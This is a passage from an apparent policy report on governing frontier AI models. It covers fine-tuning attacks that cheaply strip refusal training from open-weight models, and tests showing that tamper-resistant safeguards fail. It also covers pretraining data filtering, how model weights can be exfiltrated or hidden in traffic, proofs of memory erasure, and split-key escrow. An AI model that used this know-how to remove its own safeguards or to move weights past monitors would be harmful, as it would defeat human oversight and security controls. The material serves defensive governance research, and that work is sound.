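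*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 21 open-weight models. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a broad knowledge exam. Every model failed, scoring at least 0.74 under the most effective attack on a 0-to-1 scale of how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. The models had 8 billion weights or fewer, far smaller than frontier models, but nothing suggests that larger models resist these attacks better.

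Testers of the most capable open models have met little resistance even without trying to remove their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely got in the way of the institute's hacking tests in 2026, and that people with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training. AISI and its American counterpart later evaluated Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The model helped with offensive cyber operations without objecting, according to The Decoder.

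### Safeguards that are meant to last

Some researchers have tried to build refusals that survive further training. In one approach, the developer simulates tampering while training the model and adjusts the weights so that the tampering fails. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented such a method and described it as the first to withstand the rigorous attacks its developers had tried on it.

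Other researchers then tried their own attacks. O'Brien and colleagues cite two independent studies in which the method held up poorly against further training and also made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Hossain and colleagues tested five hardened versions of a Llama 3 model, including one that used this method, with weights published by the inventors of each defence. All five were among the 21 that failed.

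According to Hossain and colleagues, developers of defences often report that their models resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. Outside testers find that the best of these models resist several hundred. Developers tend to test the attacks they had in mind when they designed the defence. Hossain and colleagues instead tried dozens of variations of each attack on each model and kept the result that was worst for the defence, which is closer to what a determined opponent would do.

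Several hundred steps is a small obstacle. In a test by O'Brien and colleagues, 10,000 steps on a model with 6.9 billion weights took about 17 hours on two GPUs. At that pace, 500 steps would take about 50 minutes.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

If knowledge is hard to remove, a developer can try to keep the model from acquiring it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from unfiltered text. For the others, software first removed biology documents that could help someone make a biological weapon.

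The filter first ran a quick search to flag documents that contained several terms from a blocklist, so more than 90 percent of the text needed no further checks. A small classifier then read the flagged documents and decided which to drop. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8 percent of the total. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training.

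O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On the harder form of the test, the filtered models did no better than guessing, while their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall. The researchers then tried to teach the missing biology back with 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the subject. The filtered models still resisted learning it, and the researchers estimate that they withstood more than ten times as much training as models protected in post-training.

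Filtering may also become more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual words and phrases from the training data. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was less effective, equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 30. The filtered model scored around chance on medical exams but showed no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology. These models are tiny by current standards, and nobody has published a comparable test on a frontier model.

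Results from a larger model are less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in the same way, and found that it knew about as much biology as they would have expected without these changes. This doesn't contradict the other two studies, because halving a dataset is very different from removing a subject, but it suggests that partial removal achieves little. Casper and colleagues add that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and would then have to start again.

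A filtered model can also use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well when given a passage that contained the answer. A second defence, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, helped with that weakness, but nothing they tested withstood an attack that exploited both weaknesses at once. They point out that a person who can find the dangerous text could read it without a model. This is reassuring if the model only repeats what it finds, but less so if it can explain a difficult paper or notice a mistake in somebody's plan.

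Filtering suits some dangers much better than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to obey a harmful request, which a model can show without precise knowledge. It is unclear whether filtering suits hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Barnett worries most about models that can automate AI research. Filtering offers little protection against these, since no developer is likely to remove programming and machine learning from a general-purpose model.

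Filtering the pretraining data could make a lawful model less useful to a thief, but a state training its own model in secret would have no reason to do it. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help with weights that developers have already published.

### Adding a skill the model lacks

A model that refuses a request may already contain the information needed to answer it. If it doesn't, someone has to train it on suitable material, which may cost more than the computing. The dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their own models contained 24,453 documents, and its makers reported spending more than $200,000 in total on it and related datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues think that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help, and that dangerous material would be harder to assemble than this harmless substitute.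 The expense would deter an amateur but would be minor for a state with its own weapons scientists.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss tested how capable a well-funded attacker could make the model in biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a computing budget of a million dollars or more, experience in training models and access to specialist data, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss further in both areas using OpenAI's best internal methods. The company never released the resulting versions.

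The training improved the model's biology scores, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It still scored below o3, a closed model OpenAI had released four months earlier, on most of OpenAI's own tests. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

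In hacking, the extra training made almost no difference. The model had never refused these tasks, and its mistakes were mostly general ones, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on approaches that were working. On simulated networks, neither the tuned versions nor o3 completed any attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that more training aimed at hacking added little, because the model had already had extensive general training.

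| Aim | What it took | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Llama 3 (70 billion weights) refusing | 45 minutes on one GPU, under $2.50 | Safety training undone |
| Teach a filtered model the missing biology | 17 hours on two GPUs and a specialist dataset | Most of the knowledge still missing |
| Make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible | An assumed budget of at least $1 million, expert data and OpenAI's own methods | Better at biology, hardly better at hacking |

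The three rows describe different models, so they don't show what each task would cost on the same model. But the difference in scale is large enough to matter for monitoring. At about $3 per GPU-hour, a million dollars rents roughly 330,000 GPU-hours, more than twice what DeepSeek used to post-train R1. A run that size would exceed MIRI's limit on post-training, and inspectors might well find it, but they would not find the run in the first row.

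OpenAI used the study to decide whether to publish gpt-oss. The company classes a model as "High" risk in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the tuned model didn't reach that level in biology or the equivalent level in hacking. Wallace and colleagues judged that publishing the model might add a little to what people could already do in biology with open models, but wouldn't advance the frontier much.

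OpenAI was judging its own product, though it described the weaknesses of its tests. Its training data covered only some of the relevant skills, its scaffolding was simple, and most of the biology tests used harmless substitutes for the real steps. It also hadn't given rival open models the same extra training, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become. Wallace and colleagues warn against comparing each new model only with those already available, because a series of releases could together be dangerous even if each looks harmless by that standard. Casper and colleagues count more than three million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month, so a mistake would have been permanent.

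The conclusion may also become outdated quickly. The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, gives gpt-oss-120b 140.8 and o3, the closed model OpenAI used for comparison, 147.3. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI published in April 2026, scores 151.6. An attacker who started from Kimi K2.6 today would have a model that scores higher than o3 before doing any training.

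### How far open models trail the frontier

Waiting for a newer open model is therefore an alternative to training a missing skill into an older one. OpenAI's team couldn't train gpt-oss to attack a simulated network in 2025, but by June 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of 32 steps, then stalled. OpenAI and AISI used different networks, so the results for gpt-oss and GLM-5.2 are only roughly comparable.

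Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones agree fairly well. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's general index, a difference of 8 points, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI found that on short hacking tasks GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on simulated networks it matched those released just under seven months earlier. In October 2026 Epoch AI put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own index of hacking ability, according to its list of findings, *Open-weight models*.

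It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a delay of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap in hacking has narrowed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap in general ability widened from about three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026. AISI also cautions that its figures don't predict whether open models will soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models.

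Anyone content to be a few months behind the frontier has little reason to steal weights or train a model in secret. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Open models can already do some damage. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

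The delay also limits the advantage gained from a secret training run. Under an agreement like Daley's, in which both countries go on developing AI, if a violator's model only matched the best lawful ones, the public could download a comparable model some months later, so discovering the run late would do other governments little harm. A model far beyond the frontier would keep its lead for longer, especially under a ban like MIRI's.

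AISI describes the delay as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before others get the same abilities without safeguards. Four to seven months is not long to repair old software across a whole economy, and defenders have that time only because the company announces its model and lets them use it. If the run were secret, they could start preparing only once somebody detected it, and they would have to prepare without access to the model.

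## Copying weights, and why deletion is hard to prove

A government that learns of a finished model might demand its destruction. Simple arithmetic supports the claim that weights are very easy to copy, but how much anyone can prove about their deletion ranges from a good deal to almost nothing, depending on where they have been since training. The case against late detection holds that the demand would be useless because nobody can prove that every copy is gone, and that objection is stronger in some cases than in others.

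### How long a copy takes

The size of a model's file is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte (TB), or a trillion bytes. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up 1.342 TB at two bytes each (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, 2026). Rounding each weight to fit in one byte would halve the file, usually with little loss of quality.

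The table gives the time needed to send one terabyte over a connection that runs at full speed throughout.

| Connection | Speed | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary link inside an AI data centre | 400 gigabits per second | 20 seconds |
| Office or university connection | 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| Fast home connection | 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Slower home connection | 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
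| Connection capped at 1 megabyte per second | 8 megabits per second | 12 days |

A drive can be slower than the network that feeds it. *Memory Wipes*, a blog post by samdorey, describes filling a 1 TB drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second. The drive slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes, and filling it took about an hour and 35 minutes.

Such a drive costs roughly a hundred dollars. Training DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1, would cost more than $8 million at $3 per GPU-hour. A copy costs about 1/80,000 as much as the training run, so a violator that fears a raid has good reason to make several.

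### What keeps weights from leaving

Because weights are so easy to copy, a developer that wants to keep them to itself has to stop any copy from leaving. In a 2024 report for RAND, an American policy research organisation, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional criminals looking for an easy target, and level 3 organised crime groups and insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable state agencies, and level 5 those agencies' top-priority operations. The report lists 38 ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

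In 2025 Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls around its weights, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people must approve any access to the weights, and staff computers run only programs on an approved list. Shortly before that report, Anthropic amended its policy so that the standard these controls are meant to meet does not have to withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. The standard is roughly RAND's level 3 without part of the insider threat, so it does not cover attacks by a determined intelligence service.

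The promises behind these controls have also weakened. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, is organised around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and no longer contains the promise to pause in that form.

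One of Anthropic's controls limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, though the company calls these limits preliminary. The idea works because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 chips serving R1 to customers needs to send and receive about 1.4 megabytes per second. If the connection allowed no more than that, a thief using all of it would still need about eleven days to extract the weights, and customers would notice long before then.

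A thief can hide more data in the traffic of a large service. A thousand such groups would together need about 1.4 gigabytes per second, and someone who hid the weights in 1 percent of that traffic could move them in a little over a day. Image generation also sends more data than text generation. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests on a two-machine cluster, it reached about 700 kilobytes per second, close to their chosen limit of one megabyte per second. That limit applied to connections between machines and was meant to prevent training. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded it at once, so anyone who guards weights with such a limit must give somebody the authority to lift it.

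Access rules and bandwidth limits protect a developer's weights from thieves, but the people who run these protections work for the developer. When the developer or its government is the violator, they are the ones who want a copy, and they can raise the bandwidth limit for an afternoon or connect a drive.

### Proving that one device is empty

Inspectors who don't trust a machine's owner can still establish that the machine has lost its old contents. They do this by filling it completely with something else. Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, published the method in 2010 for small devices such as industrial sensors, which might harbour malicious software. The simplest version has four steps:

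1. The verifier generates random bits, exactly as many as the device's writable memory can hold, and sends them.
2. The device writes them over everything in its memory.
3. The device reads the bits back and returns them.
4. The verifier compares the returned bits with the originals.

Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns all of it must have stored all of it. If the memory holds exactly that many bits, there was no room for anything else. The proof works without trusting the device's software, because even malicious software has to overwrite itself to give the right answer.

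Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also proposed having the device return only a short checksum. The checksum's key is the last of the random bits the verifier sends, so the device can't start calculating until those bits arrive, and by then it must already have stored the rest.

The method assumes that the verifier knows how much memory the device has and that nobody has modified the hardware. An owner who had soldered in an extra memory chip could pass the test and keep all the data. The method also needs a small piece of memory that the device can read but not change, which holds the instructions for receiving and returning data. During the test, the device must communicate only with the verifier.

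That last condition matters a great deal for a machine in a data centre. If the device can send the random bits to a second computer and fetch them back on request, it passes the test without erasing anything. Until recently the remedy was to jam the device's communications or put it in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) replaces isolation with timing. After the device has filled its memory, the verifier repeatedly asks for randomly chosen blocks and times each answer. A second computer further away can't supply the block before the deadline, so the device must hold it.

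They also reduced the amount of data the verifier has to send. In one version, the verifier sends a short starting value, and the device calculates the filling from it. Each piece depends on earlier pieces in a pattern that makes a missing piece slow to recalculate, so a device that discarded some pieces to save room would miss the deadline when the verifier asked for one of them.

These protocols guarantee less than complete erasure. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) gives an example with 8 kilobytes of memory and 71 timed questions. If the verifier accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of being cheated, the guarantee covers 90 percent of the memory. One older protocol could guarantee only 1/32. Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven protocols on three small devices, the largest with 440 kilobytes of memory. They found that all seven were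 practical, although slow devices took several seconds, and that none was best in every setting.

An AI server has millions of times more memory than those devices. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, adapts the method of Bursuc and colleagues to servers with Nvidia H200 chips and has each server compute the data that fills its memory. The server must answer within one millisecond, enough time for its processor to do about 41,000 of the calculations that produce this data. The design therefore requires at least 65,536 calculations to recompute any missing piece, so the server can't replace it in time. Scaling up from tests on the H200 servers, the post estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Including the tray's 15 TB of disks raises that to about a day, because the disks are slow to write.

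Wiping a whole site is harder than multiplying those times suggests, because all the machines have to be wiped at once. Otherwise the owner could move the weights from a machine that hadn't been wiped to one that had. Network switches have memory too, and the post leaves open how to wipe it.

Every machine also needs some software to run the wipe, so a little memory can't be wiped. The post's target is less than one gigabyte per system. But with a gigabyte left on each tray, about 1,300 trays, or some 5,000 chips, could together hold a complete copy of R1. The operating system and drivers would occupy part of that space, and an inspector would have to find some other way to check the rest.

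An owner who expects the test might also try to recover the old data afterwards. Both Bursuc and Gil-Pons distinguish proofs of erasure from data destruction, which must prevent recovery even in a laboratory. For weights a government cares about, inspectors would probably want to shred the disks as well, which is cheap and would spare them most of the day-long wait.

### Copies that the verifier doesn't know about

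Suppose two developers each train a forbidden model. One keeps it only on machines the inspectors know about. The other also keeps a copy on a drive in a safe. Both then wipe every known machine under supervision. The inspectors send the same random data to both and get correct answers from both. The inspectors can't tell the developers apart by improving the protocol, because the developers differ only in a drive that isn't part of it.

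Copying weights leaves the original unchanged, so inspecting it can't show whether other copies exist. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as records of what left the site or people who know about the copies. Uranium inspectors don't have this problem, because a kilogram hidden in a safe is missing from the accounts.

Cryptographers have found a way to prove that one kind of data has been deleted and that no hidden copy remains. In quantum certified deletion, the sender encrypts a message and stores it in the states of quantum particles. The recipient can measure each particle in two ways, and measuring it one way destroys what the other would have revealed. Only one of them reveals the message. To prove deletion, the recipient measures every particle the other way and returns the results, which the sender checks against its own record. A recipient who passes can no longer read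 the message, even with the key. It can't have copied the particles beforehand, because quantum mechanics doesn't allow a perfect copy of an unknown state.

An ordinary chip can only use weights as ordinary bits, so anyone who decrypts them to run the model can also copy them. Certified deletion could therefore cover an encrypted file that its holder had never decrypted, but not a model that a developer has just trained, because the developer already has the unencrypted weights. Running a model without converting its weights to ordinary bits would take a quantum computer far beyond any in existence.

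### Where the weights have been

Inspectors are best placed when they have watched a site since before training began, because they then have evidence of everything that went in or out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. The taps compute hashes of the traffic, short fingerprints that change if the data change. The operator can't alter the data later without detection, and the inspectors don't see business secrets unless they ask.

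Inspectors can check the data later because the operator keeps the original. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, the verifier picks a random part of it to be examined in a secure facility. An operator who had sent out the weights would have to produce a file that matched the fingerprint and looked harmless.

Disguising weights as ordinary traffic may not be difficult. Baker and colleagues warn that a cluster could encode a model in outputs that appear harmless, so a verifier can't assume that traffic is what the operator says it is. The verifier could rerun a sample of the declared work on another cluster and check that the outputs match. Data could also leak through the exact timing of messages, small variations in the signal, or spare fields in network headers. Cankaya and colleagues specify a gateway that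 erases these channels without requiring either side to trust a processor that the other controls. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Others have built prototype taps, but nobody has shown that the whole system can withstand a state trying to defeat it.

Inspectors would also need to know which weights to look for, because an operator could hand over an early checkpoint for deletion and keep the finished model. Scher and Thiergart describe a remedy in which individual chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in their memory. The operator would then have to supply a training record that leads to those weights and no others. They estimated that chip-level recording was one to five years away as of June 2025.

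If all this worked and the entire site were wiped, a copy could have survived in only a few ways. Somebody could have carried a drive off the site, though searches at the door make that harder. An owner with physical access might also have read the weights from a chip's power use or other physical signals. Barnett considers this a serious problem even where tamper-proof logs exist, because a developer has far better access to its own hardware than a thief does. The premise that nobody can verify deletion is weakest in this case, since inspectors could be highly confident of it without having proof.

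But these conditions exist only when the operator did the unauthorized training at a declared site. Late detection is mostly a worry about secret sites, which have no taps.

Deletion is harder to prove when a company has held a model for a year, even if it has done nothing wrong. It has probably stored backups and many checkpoints, and put copies in several data centres, including some owned by cloud providers. It may also have made tuned versions for particular uses. Access logs would help to trace all these copies, especially if two people had to approve each transfer, but the company wrote the logs itself. A steady leak of 43 kilobytes per second, less than an ordinary video call uses, would also be enough to copy out all of R1's weights in a year.

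An honest company could remove most of the doubt by opening its records, letting inspectors interview staff, and wiping or shredding its storage in front of them. If it lied about having another copy, everyone who knew would have to stay silent, and a reward for reporting hidden copies would make that less likely. Similar access gave South Africa's nuclear disarmament much of its credibility, though inspectors there could also weigh the uranium. But the company can't rule out copies it doesn't know about. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights in month three, the company could destroy its own copies in good faith and the model would still exist.

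Once a developer has published weights, deletion is no longer realistic. Everyone who downloaded them would have to cooperate, and no list of those people exists. Cloud companies could search their storage for the published file by its fingerprint, but rounding the weights slightly changes the fingerprint while leaving the model nearly the same. If a developer shared the weights with only a few partners, Barnett thinks the authorities might be able to prevent further spread, but verifying this would be extremely difficult.

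The premise that nobody can verify deletion is therefore fully true for published weights and very nearly true for a secret run, but too strong for a model from a well-monitored site. A single hidden copy held by a state that has lost its data centres is also less dangerous than a file on thousands of computers, because the state still needs chips to use it.

### What perfect deletion would buy

Even if inspectors could be certain that every copy was gone, the developer could train the model again, so deletion would delay it by the time retraining takes. The developer would still have the data or could collect it again, and would still have the code unless the inspectors found and removed that too. Know-how is even harder to remove. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the methods behind a good model can't be isolated in one file, as weights can. They are spread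 over code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass some of them on. This makes them harder to destroy than weights and, RAND concludes, harder to protect.

The table shows how long it would take to repeat a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's (4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) if the chips ran at 30 percent of their top speed. The later columns assume that the compute needed keeps falling threefold a year.

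| Cluster | With the original methods | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 26 years | 9 years | 3 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 5 months | 7 weeks | 2½ weeks |
| 10,000 H100s | 15 days | 5 days | Under 2 days |

The times in the bottom row are so short that post-training, at 18 days or more, would take up most of the repeat. A developer that kept 10,000 chips would lose a few weeks. One with 16 chips would need years, and might not be able to train a model of that size at all. Taking away the chips therefore matters far more than deleting the weights.

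Falling training costs shorten all of these times, so deletion gains less time the longer a government waits to demand it. The research restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty would slow the fall in costs and so preserve some of that gain.

A second attempt would probably also go faster than the first, because a developer that still has its staff and notes doesn't need to repeat the experiments that led to the final run. The developer may have saved many of the deleted model's answers, which it could use to train a smaller replacement by distillation. An agreement that required deleting the weights but not the saved answers would still allow this.

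The developer would be slower the second time, because governments that now knew what to look for would be watching and some staff might have left after the discovery. A delay of a few months could matter a great deal in a crisis, since it might be long enough to negotiate, fix vulnerable software or agree on inspections. That delay is the realistic benefit of a deletion order, and it is available only if the inspectors also control the chips.

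## Escrow and custody of weights

Because nobody can fully prove that a model has been deleted, several proposals would let it continue to exist but restrict who can run it. Some are forms of escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and releases it only on conditions agreed beforehand. Others leave the weights with their developer while outsiders control the building, the key or the chips.

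### Weights that stay in one place

The simplest arrangement is to keep the weights in the data centre that produced them. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing a data centre so well that the weights can't leave, then monitoring it closely. They want to check how people use a model, which requires monitors to know about every running copy. The developer keeps the weights and the chips, while inspectors watch the perimeter. Other states can then be confident that all use of the model is visible to someone.

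Escrow fails if anyone smuggles out a copy of the weights. It also fails if the host state expels the inspectors, because the state controls the building that holds the weights. In their notes on withdrawal from their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues mention placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew. They also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. The draft itself requires only that a state give a year's notice of withdrawal and, during that year, hand over its large clusters or make them unusable.

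A stricter version guards a single device instead of a building. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a "secure weight module", a sealed machine that stores the weights, runs the model and accepts only a few kinds of request. If its sensors detected someone trying to open it, the module would erase its contents. Many current chips have a weaker form of this, called a secure enclave, which protects data even while a program is using it. But an enclave depends on dozens of other components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. Leading firms estimate that protection against tampering by a state would take 18 months to four years to develop. The complete module is probably several years away.

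Enclaves have already let two organisations share control of a model. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the non-profit OpenMined put an Anthropic model and a set of biology questions from AISI into one enclave. Anthropic couldn't read the questions, AISI couldn't read the weights, and either could refuse any computation. The evaluation ran in under two hours. The trial didn't use the largest models, and both organisations wanted it to succeed.

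### Encrypting the weights

Encrypted weights are useless without the key, which is only a few dozen bytes long, so a developer could keep the file while somebody else kept the key. This comes closer than any other arrangement to solving the problem of hidden copies, because destroying every copy of the key would disable every encrypted copy of the weights, including copies that inspectors never found.

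*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes model locking, in which chips encrypt the weights during training. Researchers could train and test the model, but nobody could run it outside authorised machines until an oversight body issued a key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a similar feature, in which a chip encrypts weights before they leave it and only specified chips can decrypt them. An agreement could then restrict a model to machines with particular protections. Locking mainly delays or controls deployment, and the first paper recommends combining it with limits that prevent dangerous weights from being produced.

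Other designs require several parties to agree. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes "multiparty control", under which the chips for a frontier training run wouldn't start until every party had approved the work cryptographically. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) uses "shared model governance" for arrangements where nobody can train or run a model without everyone's agreement. Requiring unanimity gives each party a veto, which a hostile party could use to lock the others out permanently, while a split key can be more flexible.

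### A key in three parts

The United States, China and an international technical body could each hold part of the key to an encrypted model, with any two of them able to unlock it. Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a key this way in 1979. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018) points out that several parties could control the use of an encrypted model by sharing its key.

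Here is the method with small numbers. Let the key be 42. A machine picks another number at random, say 37, and computes three shares by adding it to the key once, twice and three times. Each time it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101:

- The United States gets 42 + 37 = 79.
- China gets 42 + 74 = 116, which leaves 15.
- The technical body gets 42 + 111 = 153, which leaves 52.

The shares behave like three points on a straight line that begins at the key. Any two points determine the line, so any two parties can recover the key. The United States and China would double the first share and subtract the second, which gives 158 − 15 = 143, and dividing by 101 leaves a remainder of 42, the key. One share reveals nothing about the key. The party holding 79 knows that the key plus the random number leaves a remainder of 79 when divided by 101, but every key from 0 to 100 satisfies this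 for some random number. A real key would have up to 78 digits, and the arithmetic would be the same.

The table compares this rule with the two alternatives for three holders. A holder can keep the model locked by refusing to use its share or by destroying it.

| Rule | Holders needed to unlock the model | Holders needed to keep it locked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 1 | 3 |
| Any two of three | 2 | 2 |
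| All three | 3 | 1 |

**If one party defects.** If China stops cooperating, the United States and the technical body can still unlock the model. China cannot unlock the model alone unless it obtains a second share. If it publishes its share, the model stays locked, but anyone who later steals one of the other two shares can unlock it.

Suppose all three parties agree to disable the model, and each claims to have destroyed its share. A share is 32 bytes and fits on a scrap of paper, so its destruction is no easier to prove than that of the weights. But a party that secretly kept its share could not recover the key without a second one, and two of the three holders are rivals. This is a much better guarantee than one developer's word. Its weak point is the technical body, because a state that had recruited one of the body's staff might quietly obtain a second share. Requiring all three shares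 would make that second share useless, but any one party could then lock the others out permanently.

The split key protects only the encrypted file. If the developer copied the finished weights before encrypting them, it could use the copy without the key, and the three parties would not discover this by testing their key shares. A late checkpoint would be almost as useful to the developer as the final model, so encryption has to begin with the first checkpoint, inside hardware that never releases the weights in readable form.

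One way around this is never to assemble the model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a system in which participants train and run a model together while each holds only part of it. The system periodically transforms the parts in ways that cancel out if all of them are up to date. Parts copied before and after a transformation don't work together, so nobody can collect the model piece by piece. In tests on models with billions of weights, up to 10,000 transformations left performance unaffected and added negligible overhead. The largest frontier models are hundreds of times bigger, however, and the design is meant for people who pool their computers to earn money from the resulting model. Participants who combined parts copied at the same time could presumably still reconstruct it.

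Splitting the key between two parties doesn't protect the weights from anyone who can break into the machine that runs them, however carefully the parties guard their shares. Ordinary chips can't run encrypted weights, so that machine has to combine the two shares, recover the key and decrypt the file. It must keep the key inside and release only the model's answers, because a party that saw the key could copy it and decrypt the weights without the other.

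A single altered device may be enough to steal a model, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The paper suggests examining a random sample of finished devices in detail, for example one in a thousand. If an attacker had slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the sample would include at least one of them 63 percent of the time, but it would include a single altered device only 0.1 percent of the time. Sampling can therefore catch a violator who needs many altered chips for a secret training run, but it would almost certainly miss one who needs a single chip to steal a model.

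The same paper proposes a better design for two blocs that don't trust each other. Each bloc would design and build its own security processor to the same specification. Every operation would pass through both processors, and the device would lock itself if their results differed. Several nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc, would protect the part that compares the results. Either bloc could then trust the device without trusting the other's components. The paper suggests this might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 percent, which seems affordable for something this valuable.

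Somebody also has to create the key and replace it from time to time. In today's enclaves, the hardware vendor does this by default, as Gekker and colleagues note. Most AI chips are Nvidia's, so China would be relying on an American company. Another approach, homomorphic encryption, allows calculations on numbers that stay encrypted, so no machine would have to decrypt the weights. So far it has been far too slow for large models.

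Even a perfect device has to release the model's answers, and someone who collected enough of them could train an imitation by distillation. Gekker and colleagues suggest limiting how much each answer reveals and watching for suspicious patterns of requests, but they regard the problem as unsolved for many uses.

### Checkpoints for an international body

The MIRI draft has a provision that resembles escrow. For any training run large enough to need approval, the state must give the treaty's technical body checkpoints of the model on request, including the final one. Scher and colleagues leave the details of this monitoring to an annex they have not written.

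The provision is meant to inform the technical body, which may test the models and use the results to decide whether the limits on compute are still low enough. The provision doesn't stop anybody from using the model, because the developer keeps its own copy. Other states may receive a summary of the results but don't get the model unless its owner agrees. The body's director-general can share more, even with the public, if that may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

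As a form of custody, this arrangement is weak because it applies only to runs that a state has declared, and because every checkpoint that leaves the developer's site is another copy that could be stolen. The draft would let the technical body avoid this risk of theft by running its tests at a monitored data centre instead of its own facilities. Inspectors are already barred from removing data or storage devices from a training site. An annex that kept all testing on site would give the technical body most of what it needs without creating a second copy.

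The draft is less clear about the weights from a forbidden run. Once a state has halted such a run, the run may resume only with the technical body's approval, but the article on training doesn't specify who keeps the weights in the meantime. Storing them in an encrypted file with a split key would fill that gap, provided that the developer had no other copy.

### A reserve to fall back on

*AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, plans custody of weights for the case where an agreement between the United States and China fails. The scenario, called "Plan A", is a recommendation in the form of a story in which the two countries act together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. One of the project's members estimates about a 50 percent chance that such a deal would collapse or seriously degrade within ten years.

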